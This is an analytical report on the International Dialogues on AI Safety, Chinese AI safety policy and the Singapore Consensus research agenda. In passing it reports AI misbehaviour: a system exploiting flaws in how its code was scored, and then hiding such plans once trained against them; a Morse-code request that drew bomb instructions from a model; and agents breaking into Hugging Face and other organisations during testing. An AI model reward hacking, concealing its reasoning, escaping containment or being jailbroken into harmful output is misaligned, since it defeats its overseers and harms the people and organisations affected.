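The group seems to finish its wording in English, since Tsinghua AIR presents the English version of the London text as the original and the Chinese as the official translation. The English ends with a warning of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", but the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. Similarly, AI "may" pose an existential risk in the English version of the Ditchley Park statement, but will pose one in the Chinese. These differences look like careless translation rather than disagreement. Still, a Chinese official who reads only the Chinese text gets a different message, and participants who are less fluent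 in English have less chance to shape the original.

### Who signed

The table counts the signatories of the first four statements by the country of their institution at the time. The Ditchley Park count comes from the 2023 press release, and the others come from later lists on the Dialogues' website. One copy of the Venice list omits Zhang and Dawn Song of Berkeley, but IDAIS marks both as signatories in another, so the table includes them. The text of Tsinghua University's account of the London dialogue names only the four founders.

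| Institution in | Ditchley Park, 2023 | Beijing, 2024 | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |
| United States | 6 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Canada | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rest of Europe | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Singapore | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Africa, Latin America or India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OECD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No institution given | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
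| Total | 19 | 24 | 33 | 32 |

Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, also appears on the lists without an institution, but the table counts her under China. Like Tandon's figures for the IPCC, these counts show where people work, not their nationality.

Chinese institutions' share of signatories rose from about a fifth at Ditchley Park to more than half in Beijing and nearly half in Shanghai. Holding a meeting in China clearly helped, but Chinese institutions also supplied over a third of the signatories in Venice. The American figures include staff of the organisers, among them the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. In Venice, six of the eleven American signatories worked for the Forum, for FAR.AI, then its parent organisation, or for the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the event. Without those six, signatories at Chinese institutions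 outnumber those at American ones by 12 to 5.

Of the 58 people who signed at least one of the four statements, 25 are counted as Chinese. Seven people signed all four: the founders (Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. The Dialogues balance Chinese and Western participation better than the IPCC did for most of its history. Chinese scientists were among the founders, Chinese institutions co-hosted a meeting, and there were enough Chinese signatories to make them hard to outvote. It is not known how much of the text they wrote.

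### Two blocs

The organisers describe the meetings as being between Chinese and Western scientists. Their 2023 release announced a joint strategy by scientists "from China and the West", and their Venice release opened with "Western and Chinese scientists". After the Beijing meeting, Bengio praised the chance to bring together experts from China and the West. Journalists used similar terms, as in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

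The signatures support this description, and the Western signatories come mostly from a few countries. Institutions in China, the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom account for 94 of the 108 signatures on the first four statements. No signatory is listed at an institution in Japan or South Korea, although both countries have substantial AI industries. Only two signatories are listed at institutions outside China and the West, both in Singapore. They are Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs the country's AI safety institute, and Ong Chen Hui, a government official.

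The open letter of October 2026 had signatories from 34 countries, while these four statements had signatories from eight. But that count overstates how many countries shaped the letter, because hundreds of people can sign a text that a handful wrote. By the tests that the climate panel suggested, a scientist who spends three days arguing over a draft has more influence than one who signs a letter online.

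Defenders of the narrow circle can reply that these countries build the frontier systems. The London signatories wrote that "leading AI jurisdictions have a particular responsibility for coordination", and singled out the United States and China. If only American and Chinese developers can build a model that could disable a power grid, an agreement to delay its release depends on them. Adding thirty other countries would not make up for the absence of either. A small group also agrees faster, as Adan conceded, and bringing in China alone filled a serious gap.

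This is a good reason for the United States and China to meet, but it would justify the Dialogues' guest list better if more people who build frontier models had signed. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a Western frontier developer on the first four lists of signatories, with no one from OpenAI, Google or Meta. More Chinese companies were represented, including Zhipu AI, ByteDance and StepFun, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were missing. Most signatories were professors or worked for research institutes and non-profits. Their independence is valuable in such talks, but a professor in Toronto has no more power over OpenAI's releases than one in Nairobi.

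The reply is also weaker for some demands than for others. A buyer who cannot get a dangerous DNA sequence in one country can try another, so screening works only if nearly every country with DNA-making companies takes part. In London the signatories asked for particular attention to regions whose weak biological defences put everyone at risk, and scientists from those regions would know best what their laboratories and hospitals lack. The market penalty proposed in Beijing would have applied to countries whose scientists had no part in the proposal.

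Russell, one of the founders, noted at an event on AI safety coordination that a few countries develop AI but its effects are global, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. At the same event, Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat, cited the Report and the Singapore Consensus as examples of how countries without frontier AI can still influence its governance.

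The meetings need to be small and private, but that doesn't determine who should attend. Scientists from Singapore signed in both Beijing and Venice, and the group still reached some of its most ambitious conclusions. Including a few people from India, Brazil or Kenya would probably not have prevented this.

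## Did the Dialogues affect Chinese policy?

The demands in the five statements are most likely to have influenced policy in China, where several signatories advise the government. Since the first meeting, Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI, and his government has backed a national counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is harder to establish how much the Dialogues contributed to these developments.

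### The scientists and the state

Andrew Yao, one of the Dialogues' two Chinese founders, is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. His undergraduate programme at Tsinghua supplies graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering, that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The other Chinese founder, Zhang Ya-Qin, was a senior adviser to the first full edition of the Report.

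Xue Lan studies technology policy at Tsinghua and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on AI modelled on the brain and sits on a national committee on AI governance. He also directs a Beijing city safety institute, which appears to test Chinese models.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that academics like these often carry policy ideas to the Chinese government. They bring technical knowledge and news from abroad, and many advise senior Party leaders. Xue, for example, chaired an advisory body to the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI always under human control. Academics are also constrained, because university presidents are generally Party officials, who keep research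 in line with national goals.

### From Ditchley Park to Paris

Singer and his co-authors studied the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which calls itself China's version of an AI safety institute. Their study, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Interviews are useful here because governments rarely explain in public why they adopted an idea. But people who helped to build an organisation tend to remember their own efforts as decisive, and no official in the study credits the Dialogues with a decision.

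Before 2023, Chinese rules on AI dealt mainly with content that the Party considered harmful. According to the study, around that year the government began to put more weight on economic growth, and experts began to talk about catastrophic risks from future systems. In May 2023, Chinese academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement, organised by an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The first Dialogue followed in October, and the Bletchley Park summit soon after.

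At Bletchley, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy. In June 2024, at a conference held by the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, several Chinese panellists were enthusiastic about creating one in China. A month later, at the Third Plenum, the Communist Party's leaders set out economic and social plans for the next five years, which included the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system".

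The goal was ambiguous because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also means security, and the Party listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cybersecurity. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. A provincial official went further in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, calling for research on frontier safety and on controlling general-purpose models. Some observers concluded that the leadership cared about frontier risks, but the decision itself does not show this.

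Several groups then competed to become the national institute. Zeng had already announced a Chinese AI Safety Network, and other would-be institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. The association launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Because it is a network of existing bodies, the government did not have to choose between the competing groups. Fu Ying, the former diplomat who signed some of the Dialogues' statements, presented it to foreign audiences.

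Singer and colleagues see the association as a victory for a small group of Chinese experts who had warned about catastrophic risks for years, but they trace its international origins to Bletchley. They describe the Dialogues as one of several occasions on which these experts met foreign colleagues, and they do not try to measure what each meeting contributed.

### A body that faces abroad

The association's eight founding members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry. Its main job is to represent China in talks with other countries. The British and American institutes also test models at home, but Singer and colleagues found "few signs" that the association was doing this. It did not seem to have its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a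 year.

Other details are consistent with this view. The association gave Tsinghua's address and telephone number as its own, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also concludes that China had built an "engagement platform" where observers had expected a supervisor.

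The clearest trace of the Dialogues is in the text that the association presented in Paris, five months after the Venice meeting. The English version calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. Red lines were the subject of the Beijing statement, and early-warning thresholds were central to the Venice one. The association probably took these ideas from the Dialogues, since Yao and Xue helped to build it. But the Chinese version leaves out the thresholds and calls only for early warning about such systems, which need not commit anyone to measuring a model as a threshold would.

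By July 2026 the association was paying more attention to testing. It held a closed workshop on evaluating frontier AI for more than 70 people during that year's World AI Conference, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao described a Tsinghua team's work on automated safety tests, and the organisers said that the association would continue "representing China" in exchanges with other institutes. Other organisations still seem to do the testing itself. One of the two industry-ministry bodies, for instance, invited companies to register their models for its 2026 assessments and planned to publish the results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports. Participation in these assessments is presumably voluntary.

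The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* concludes that Beijing still "lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The United States is little better off, since no single American institution is responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release.

### Speeches and standards

Singer and colleagues thought the World AI Conference of July 2025 would show how seriously China's leaders took frontier safety and whether they would make concrete commitments. The results were mixed. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, the premier, Li Qiang, gave opening remarks, and the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI in April, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. The conference also released a global action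 plan with detailed safety proposals, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

The leaders' language has since moved closer to that of the scientists. After the April 2025 briefing, the Politburo had warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and wanted systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time and said that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In September the main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, TC260, published the third version of its safety framework. It raised the possibility that AI that improves itself might develop faster than people can foresee or control, listed deception as a risk, and covered reports of models resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment.

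Xi's words and the framework's appear in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the race to build superhuman AI. MIRI chose passages that show China's willingness to cooperate, so they need to be read beside less encouraging ones:

- The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI but no new legal requirements, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* explains. New guidelines on emergency response mention frontier risks only briefly.
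- A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.
- CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers mostly consider AI powerful but governable.

The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) ranks human control seventh among its fifteen points, after six on innovation, industry, open source, data, energy and jobs. The eighth point is that leading companies "should" equip their models with guardrails, but the statement doesn't specify any consequences for companies that don't.

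Zhou Bowen's appointment connects the standards to the Dialogues more directly than any speech. His Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the 2025 Dialogue, and he now chairs a TC260 working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. He may have brought these ideas from the Dialogue, but as director of a laboratory that studies AI safety, he could easily have held them already.

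### The governments start talking

Chinese and American officials held talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The scientists met three times in that interval, in Venice, Shanghai and London. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that Fu leads, lists the Dialogues among the forums where experts were already discussing what governments might do about misuse. She thinks the main obstacles are political, not technical.

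In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue. AI came up on 20 September at trade talks in New York led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Five days later the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI) and a channel for reporting serious incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which kinds of incident would be reported and what the warnings would contain. The Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

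In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", a broader statement that committed him to less. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both statements. The dispute over American restrictions on advanced chips continued, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

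The Dialogues had asked for both pre-release testing and warnings about incidents. But trade officials led the September talks, and the two governments had an obvious reason to discuss accidents after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The scientists may have made the subject more familiar, though there is no public evidence that they put it on the agenda.

### Why nobody can isolate the effect

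Each idea that reached Chinese policy could have come from somewhere other than the Dialogues.

| Idea | In the Dialogues | In Chinese policy or official talks | Another possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021 |
| Early warning | Venice, September 2024 | Politburo session, April 2025 | Risk thresholds that developers promised at the Seoul summit, May 2024 |
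| Emergency response | Venice, September 2024 | Politburo session, April 2025 | Speech by China's UN ambassador, July 2023 |
| Testing before release | Shanghai, July 2025 | Bessent's account of the official dialogue, November 2026 | British and American institutes, from November 2023 |

The first and third rows are the strongest evidence against giving the Dialogues much credit, because they show that Chinese officials did not learn about loss of control there. Xi's call in 2026 to keep AI "always under human control" repeats almost word for word the norms that Xue's advisory body published in 2021, two years before the Dialogues began. In July 2023, three months before the first Dialogue at Ditchley Park, China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" and that countries needed ways to detect and respond to risks.

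The Dialogues' influence is also hard to isolate because the same people were involved in several efforts. Yao and Xue took part in the Dialogues and co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* warning of extreme risks. Zeng signed the extinction statement, advised the UN and contributed to the Report. If one of them persuaded a minister, even he probably could not say which meeting the argument came from.

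China's leaders also had their own reasons. The AI safety institutes at first formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as an attempt to be included. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the Party backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July 2026, reflects the same ambition. Analysts in Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* saw it as an attempt to make rules and to offer developing countries an alternative to American technology.

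A government that mostly wants status should send delegates abroad and do little at home, while a worried one should test models and restrain its companies even when foreigners are not watching. In 2025 the association seemed to fit the first pattern. TC260's framework is some evidence of the second, because its main readers are Chinese developers, but a regulator delaying a Chinese model because of its capabilities would be stronger evidence. The two motives can also work together. Leaders who wanted a role in international discussions needed people whom foreign scientists trusted, and the Dialogues had helped Yao, Xue and Fu earn that trust. This modest effect is the most plausible one the Dialogues had on Chinese policy.

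### Whose views the Chinese scientists express

The Chinese scientists depend on institutions that the Party controls, and several belong to an association that claims to represent the country. Chinese scientific bodies can sound very much like the government. In April 2026, 16 societies issued a joint initiative on AI governance that opposed "technological hegemony" and exclusive "small circles", both familiar phrases in Chinese diplomacy. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* adds that their parent association and several other groups had just boycotted an international AI conference that had barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing American sanctions. Scientists could have been angry about the ban without any instruction from the government.

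Yet some of the Chinese scientists have said things that no ministry would. The government wants to speed up AI, but Zeng signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Yao's talk of elimination goes well beyond Xi's cautious language. Chinese scientists also signed the Beijing statement, which proposed a market penalty for countries whose rules failed an international audit. Their government values sovereignty highly and objects to foreign restrictions on its technology, so it is hard to believe that officials wrote that proposal, though they evidently tolerated it.

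Their blunt warnings are about AI in general, and in China it is much safer to say that machines might destroy humanity than to say that a particular ministry has failed to supervise a particular company. They are probably expressing their own views about the danger, but are more careful about assigning blame.

Western participants face a different kind of pressure. Xiao says that researchers who join such talks in good faith worry about trouble with travel or academic exchanges, and that American and Chinese scientists have fewer and fewer chances to meet. A Western professor can criticise her government without losing her job, but she may avoid a meeting in Beijing because of what her funders or officials at home would think.

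### Influence in the other direction

Chinese ideas may also have changed the Dialogues. The best example is the phrase "global public good", which was already in the English text from Ditchley Park. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper on AI safety as a global public good, with Xue as lead drafter, and two months later the phrase became the title of the Venice statement. The phrase may have started with the Western side, but Chinese scholars seem to have developed the idea before it became the main theme of a joint text.

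The two sides had reason to disagree about open-weight models, because many of the leading ones are Chinese. Bengio has warned that releasing the weights of increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. When Fu introduced the association in 2025, she replied that open models may be easier to misuse but also make problems easier to find. Her argument suits Chinese companies, but that doesn't make it wrong. Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the Hugging Face breach. The London signatories asked for safeguards on open-weight models but not a ban, which could be a compromise between Bengio and Fu or simply what biosecurity specialists recommended.

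Chinese policy has also reached Western readers through the Report. China Daily noted with satisfaction that the 2026 edition highlighted the second version of TC260's framework and the voluntary safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Singer and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who both study Chinese AI governance, contributed to that edition. Much of what English-speaking experts know about Chinese AI governance comes from this small circle, and Western scientists may have learned more about Chinese policy from the circle's publications than from a three-day Dialogue.

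## Who wrote the Singapore Consensus, and what did they agree on?

The scientists in the Dialogues advised governments on what to do about AI. The Singapore Consensus, which several of the same people helped to draft, covers only what researchers should study. The narrower subject probably made it easier to bring American companies, Chinese laboratories and government safety institutes together.

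### Twelve days

The government held its meeting on 26 April 2025, when many AI researchers were already in Singapore for the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. More than 100 people took part, too many to write a survey of a whole field in a day, so the planning committee had prepared a draft. According to Song and colleagues, the draft combined research proposals from the Report with 13 existing agendas and surveys. Five of these carry the name of an institution: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British AI safety institute and NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese scientists contributed to at least one of the others, the 2024 *Science* article that Yao and Xue co-wrote.

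Song and colleagues report that participants commented in person and in writing, and that the organisers published the text on 8 May. Twelve days is enough time to correct and add to a draft but hardly enough to rethink it. The published text includes neither the draft nor the comments, so outsiders cannot compare them the way they can with the IPCC's reviews.

The Singapore Consensus recommends some of its drafters' own work. It twice recommends a method for weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, which comes from an MIT group that includes Max Tegmark, a member of both the committee and the writing team. It also recommends "Scientist AI", Bengio's proposal for a system that has no goals of its own and blocks dangerous actions by systems that do. Researchers naturally recommend what they are working on, and both ideas may deserve the attention, but participants who preferred other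 ideas had to persuade the committee to add them.

### Who was on the list

The table shows the number of people named in the 2025 edition, and of those who ran the 2026 edition, by the location of their institution. Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy, is included as Chinese. The five writing coordinators for 2025 are also among that year's 106 contributors.

| Institution in | 2025 committee | 2025 writing coordinators | 2025 contributors | 2026 committee | 2026 writing coordinators |
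|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America or Europe | 5 | 3 | 66 | 6 | 3 |
| China | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Singapore | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| Elsewhere, or an international body | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 106 | 14 | 7 |

In 2025 Chinese institutions had a quarter of the committee's seats but supplied only 12% of the contributors. Three months later, they supplied nearly half of the signatories at the Shanghai Dialogue. None of the five people who coordinated the writing worked at a Chinese institution. The last row of the table covers two people from Japan's safety institute, two from South Korea's, an Australian government scientist, an OECD official and Nayat Sanchez-Pi, who had posts in Chile and at the French research institute Inria. No contributor worked at an institution in Africa, India or any South-East Asian country other than Singapore.

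The meeting attracted more people from Western frontier AI companies than the Dialogues had. Eleven contributors listed an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, whereas the first four Dialogue statements had one signatory from such a company. The Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia AI, and none came from a company. Government staff came from the British, French, Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. The only American official listed worked for New York City.

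### Three areas of research

The committee sorted the research into three areas: assessing how dangerous a system is, building safer systems, and controlling systems once people are using them.

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In an "uplift study", researchers compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system. The difference shows how much the system helps an attacker, which testing the model alone cannot measure. Song and colleagues admit that tests are not yet good enough to rule out a dangerous ability. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it reliably gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code.

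The Singapore Consensus also calls for a way to let outsiders test a model without letting them steal it. Ideally, the tester could not see the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and the developer could not see which tests were run, so it could not prepare the model for them.

The second area is development, in which engineers specify what a system should do, check that this is what people need, build it, and verify that it does what they specified. Each step can go wrong. For example, OpenAI found a system exploiting flaws in how its programming work was scored and writing "let's hack" in its reasoning. When the company trained it not to make such plans, it learned to hide them.

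One of the committee's more distinctive proposals is research on AI systems that deliberately lack autonomy, generality or intelligence. According to Song and colleagues, AI is hardest to control when it combines all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very intelligent in one domain but does not act by itself. A robotic lawnmower acts by itself but can do only one thing. The same text describes more powerful agents as a core focus of AI developers, who are trying to combine all three properties. Employees of those companies could endorse the research without their employers changing any plans.

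Control covers what happens after release. Some methods are familiar from other industries, such as off-switches, records of what a system did, and people who can override its decisions. Others deal with AI that might resist being controlled. The committee also included tools for tracking AI in society, such as marking AI-generated images or tracing where specialised chips go. It gave a single paragraph to society's ability to recover from accidents and misuse.

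### Where rivals gain by sharing

The committee's most useful idea for international talks is the "area of mutual interest", meaning safety research or information that competitors would share for selfish reasons. Its model is aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards because a crash frightens passengers away from both. Tegmark made the same argument to Davies (2025) in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, saying that the companies want to share their safety concerns and "don't have to share their secret sauce".

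Accident reports are the clearest case, and an invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose two AI companies each face a 10% chance of a serious incident every year. An incident costs the company responsible 100 units and its rival 40, because customers and regulators lose confidence in both. A company that learns exactly how its rival's system failed can cut its own risk to 6%.

By reporting its failures, a company therefore saves 4% of 40, or 1.6 units, even if its rival tells it nothing. If a report does less harm than that through embarrassment and legal trouble, the company should publish it out of pure self-interest. If the harm is 3 units, a company that reports alone loses 1.4. But if both report, each also saves 4% of 100 from its rival's lessons and comes out 2.6 ahead. Unfortunately, each would do even better by reading its rival's reports and publishing none, which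 is worth 4 units.

Self-interest is enough to make rivals share information only when sharing does them little harm. Otherwise, they need a rule or a trusted body to make sure everyone contributes. In aviation, governments investigate crashes and publish the findings even if the manufacturer objects. Song and colleagues stress that manufacturers share accident data voluntarily, which makes the comparison with AI seem more straightforward than it is.

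The events of 2026 fit the example. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations during testing. An early, detailed report from one company would have given the others a reason to check their own test environments.

Some safety information is dangerous to share. Song and colleagues think a country might gain by warning others that a new model could help criminals everywhere, but might not want to share its methods for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities. Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, the academic paper that Song and colleagues cite for the whole idea. They compare four areas of research and warn that tests for chemical,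 biological or nuclear capabilities involve national security information that could leak to a rival. Saad Siddiqui and his co-author Robert Trager contributed to the Consensus.

Exchanging incident reports suits the United States and China better than it suits most countries, because a state needs reports of its own to offer in return. A country without frontier models has no accidents in its own laboratories to report, though its hospitals and banks could report failures of the foreign models they use. The Consensus does not specify whether "serious AI incidents" includes such failures.

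### What "consensus" means here

The Singapore Consensus lists people as contributors and notes that they gave their views "in their individual capacities", unlike the Dialogue statements, which scientists sign. Two OpenAI staff were on the list, but this did not commit the company to funding any of the research, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences made no such commitment either. Contributors had no obvious way to record disagreement with a paragraph.

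The text does report one disagreement among experts. Quoting the Report, Song and colleagues write that some consider loss of control implausible in the next several years, while others think it likely. Both groups can support research into the question, since it might show who is right. They would probably disagree about how much of a limited budget that research deserves, but the 2025 text doesn't allocate one.

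The committee tried to include the topics that participants suggested, which explains much of the agreement. Adding a topic to a list takes nothing away from the others, whereas ranking them would have forced people to choose, for instance, between work on off-switches and studies of AI's effect on jobs. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement but add that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize* the research objectives". That is a large exception for a document about priorities, and they do not explain who disagreed or about what.

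The contributors also agreed to study some of the hardest questions rather than answer them. They called for research on red lines, while the scientists in Beijing had already named five. They did not discuss who should pay, whether a developer should stop if the research fails, or whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. Leaving these out was reasonable for a technical document, and employees of six competing companies would probably not have agreed on them in twelve days. But the result is an agreement that certain research is worthwhile, which few people working in AI safety would have denied beforehand.

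A shared list still has some value. A government that wants to fund safety research for the first time can use it instead of choosing between the agendas of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also gives Chinese and American researchers a common vocabulary, although the committee presented its definitions as its own usage and did not claim they were better than others.

### After Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the joint declaration. Tegmark told Davies that this left a "misimpression" that people disagree about AI safety, and that Singapore had shown otherwise. He is partly right, because the experts in Singapore, including three from Britain's safety institute, agreed on far more than the headlines from Paris suggested.

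But the Singapore Consensus is a list of research topics drawn up by individuals, so it does not settle the disagreement between governments over a political text in Paris. The people who attended were researchers, company staff and officials, though Davies's phrase "leaders from 11 countries" makes the meeting sound like another summit. The American federal government, whose refusal to sign the Paris text had done most to create the impression of discord, did not take part. Xue called the document a sign that "the global community is coming together", but judging by the affiliations on the list, the participants were based only in Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, China, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

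### Why Singapore

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, explained the government's motives when she opened the second meeting in May 2026. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she said that Singapore wanted to be a leading AI hub but could not outspend the biggest countries, so it would compete on trust, as a place where companies and researchers know that somebody takes the risks seriously. She described safety as part of the country's "value proposition". The government also had a commercial reason to host the world's safety researchers, because it was starting a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI systems.

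Teo also worried about depending on systems that a few foreign companies control and that Singapore cannot fully inspect. She said smaller countries might not shape the technology individually, but together they could influence the rules. She asked the global AI community to "broaden participation".

As a neutral host with good relations with both the US and China, Singapore can bring together people who would find it awkward to meet in Washington or Beijing. At a forum on China in September 2026, another minister, Tan Kiat How, compared its role in AI to its position as a financial centre, where firms from many countries do business with confidence. He wanted countries to agree on testing, safeguards and incident reports so that competition "does not become recklessness", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026).

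Singapore is less convincing as a go-between for its own region. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which helped to run the meeting, describe the Consensus as a common language for ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and argue that research should take regional needs into account from the start. But the other members of ASEAN had no contributors to the 2025 text, so they received a finished document. The officials point to a separate exercise in which experts from Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and other Asian countries tested advanced models for problems with regional languages and values. Most contributors to the Consensus could not have done this work, and the conference would have been a natural place to present the results.

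### The second edition

Song and colleagues call the Consensus a "living document", and a new edition came out in July after a second meeting. IMDA organised that meeting because AI agents were spreading and misuse was growing, according to its *International Scientific Exchange 2026*.

The biggest change is a fourth area, societal resilience, which in 2025 was a short paragraph at the end of the control chapter. Bengio and colleagues argue that the past year's incidents showed prevention was not enough. They estimate that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the closed ones, so dangerous abilities soon reach people no company can monitor. Hospitals, banks and software makers therefore need to be able to withstand attacks. The research they recommend includes faster repair of software flaws, shared incident reporting and ways to identify AI agents online.

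The organisers also added a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to trace what it did and interrupt it. The report is closer to industrial practice than to a research agenda. It gives Chinese, American, European and Singaporean rules as background for each principle.

Chinese companies also joined the list of contributors, with people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei appearing alongside staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. DeepSeek was still absent. India's electronics ministry, the Abu Dhabi company G42 and the UN Development Programme were also represented. No other document in this series of efforts had drawn so many employees of competing Chinese and Western developers, which is the best evidence that Singapore's neutrality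 is useful.

Chinese institutions also gained a larger share of the committee, with 5 of its 14 members, including Yao and Zhou Bowen. Their influence over the text is harder to judge because the committee's job had changed. It wrote the consultation draft in 2025, but in 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, it received an updated text for comment along with the participants. One of the three lead writers in 2026, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, was now from a Chinese organisation. The other two, Stephen Casper of Harvard and Sören Mindermann of Cambridge, had also coordinated the writing of the 2025 text, which the three were revising.

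In the conclusion, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors from "some, but not all, parts of the world" drafted the document in English, and that billions of people do not use generative AI or even the internet. They also go beyond research, writing that a race between great powers is in nobody's interest and that many recent incidents happened because companies had too little incentive to use existing safety methods. If so, a better list of research topics would not have prevented those incidents. Both editions exclude policy research, but the second ends by asking governments for rules on transparency and reporting.

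### Money and follow-up

Teo said she was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the projects in the Consensus, but named neither a donor nor a sum. She hoped the projects would move the group "from dialogue to action", which suggests that little had started in the first year. In its introduction, the 2026 edition does not mention any grant or joint project that grew out of the previous one. Individual scientists may well have started collaborations after meeting in Singapore without this being reported, since such collaborations rarely make the news.

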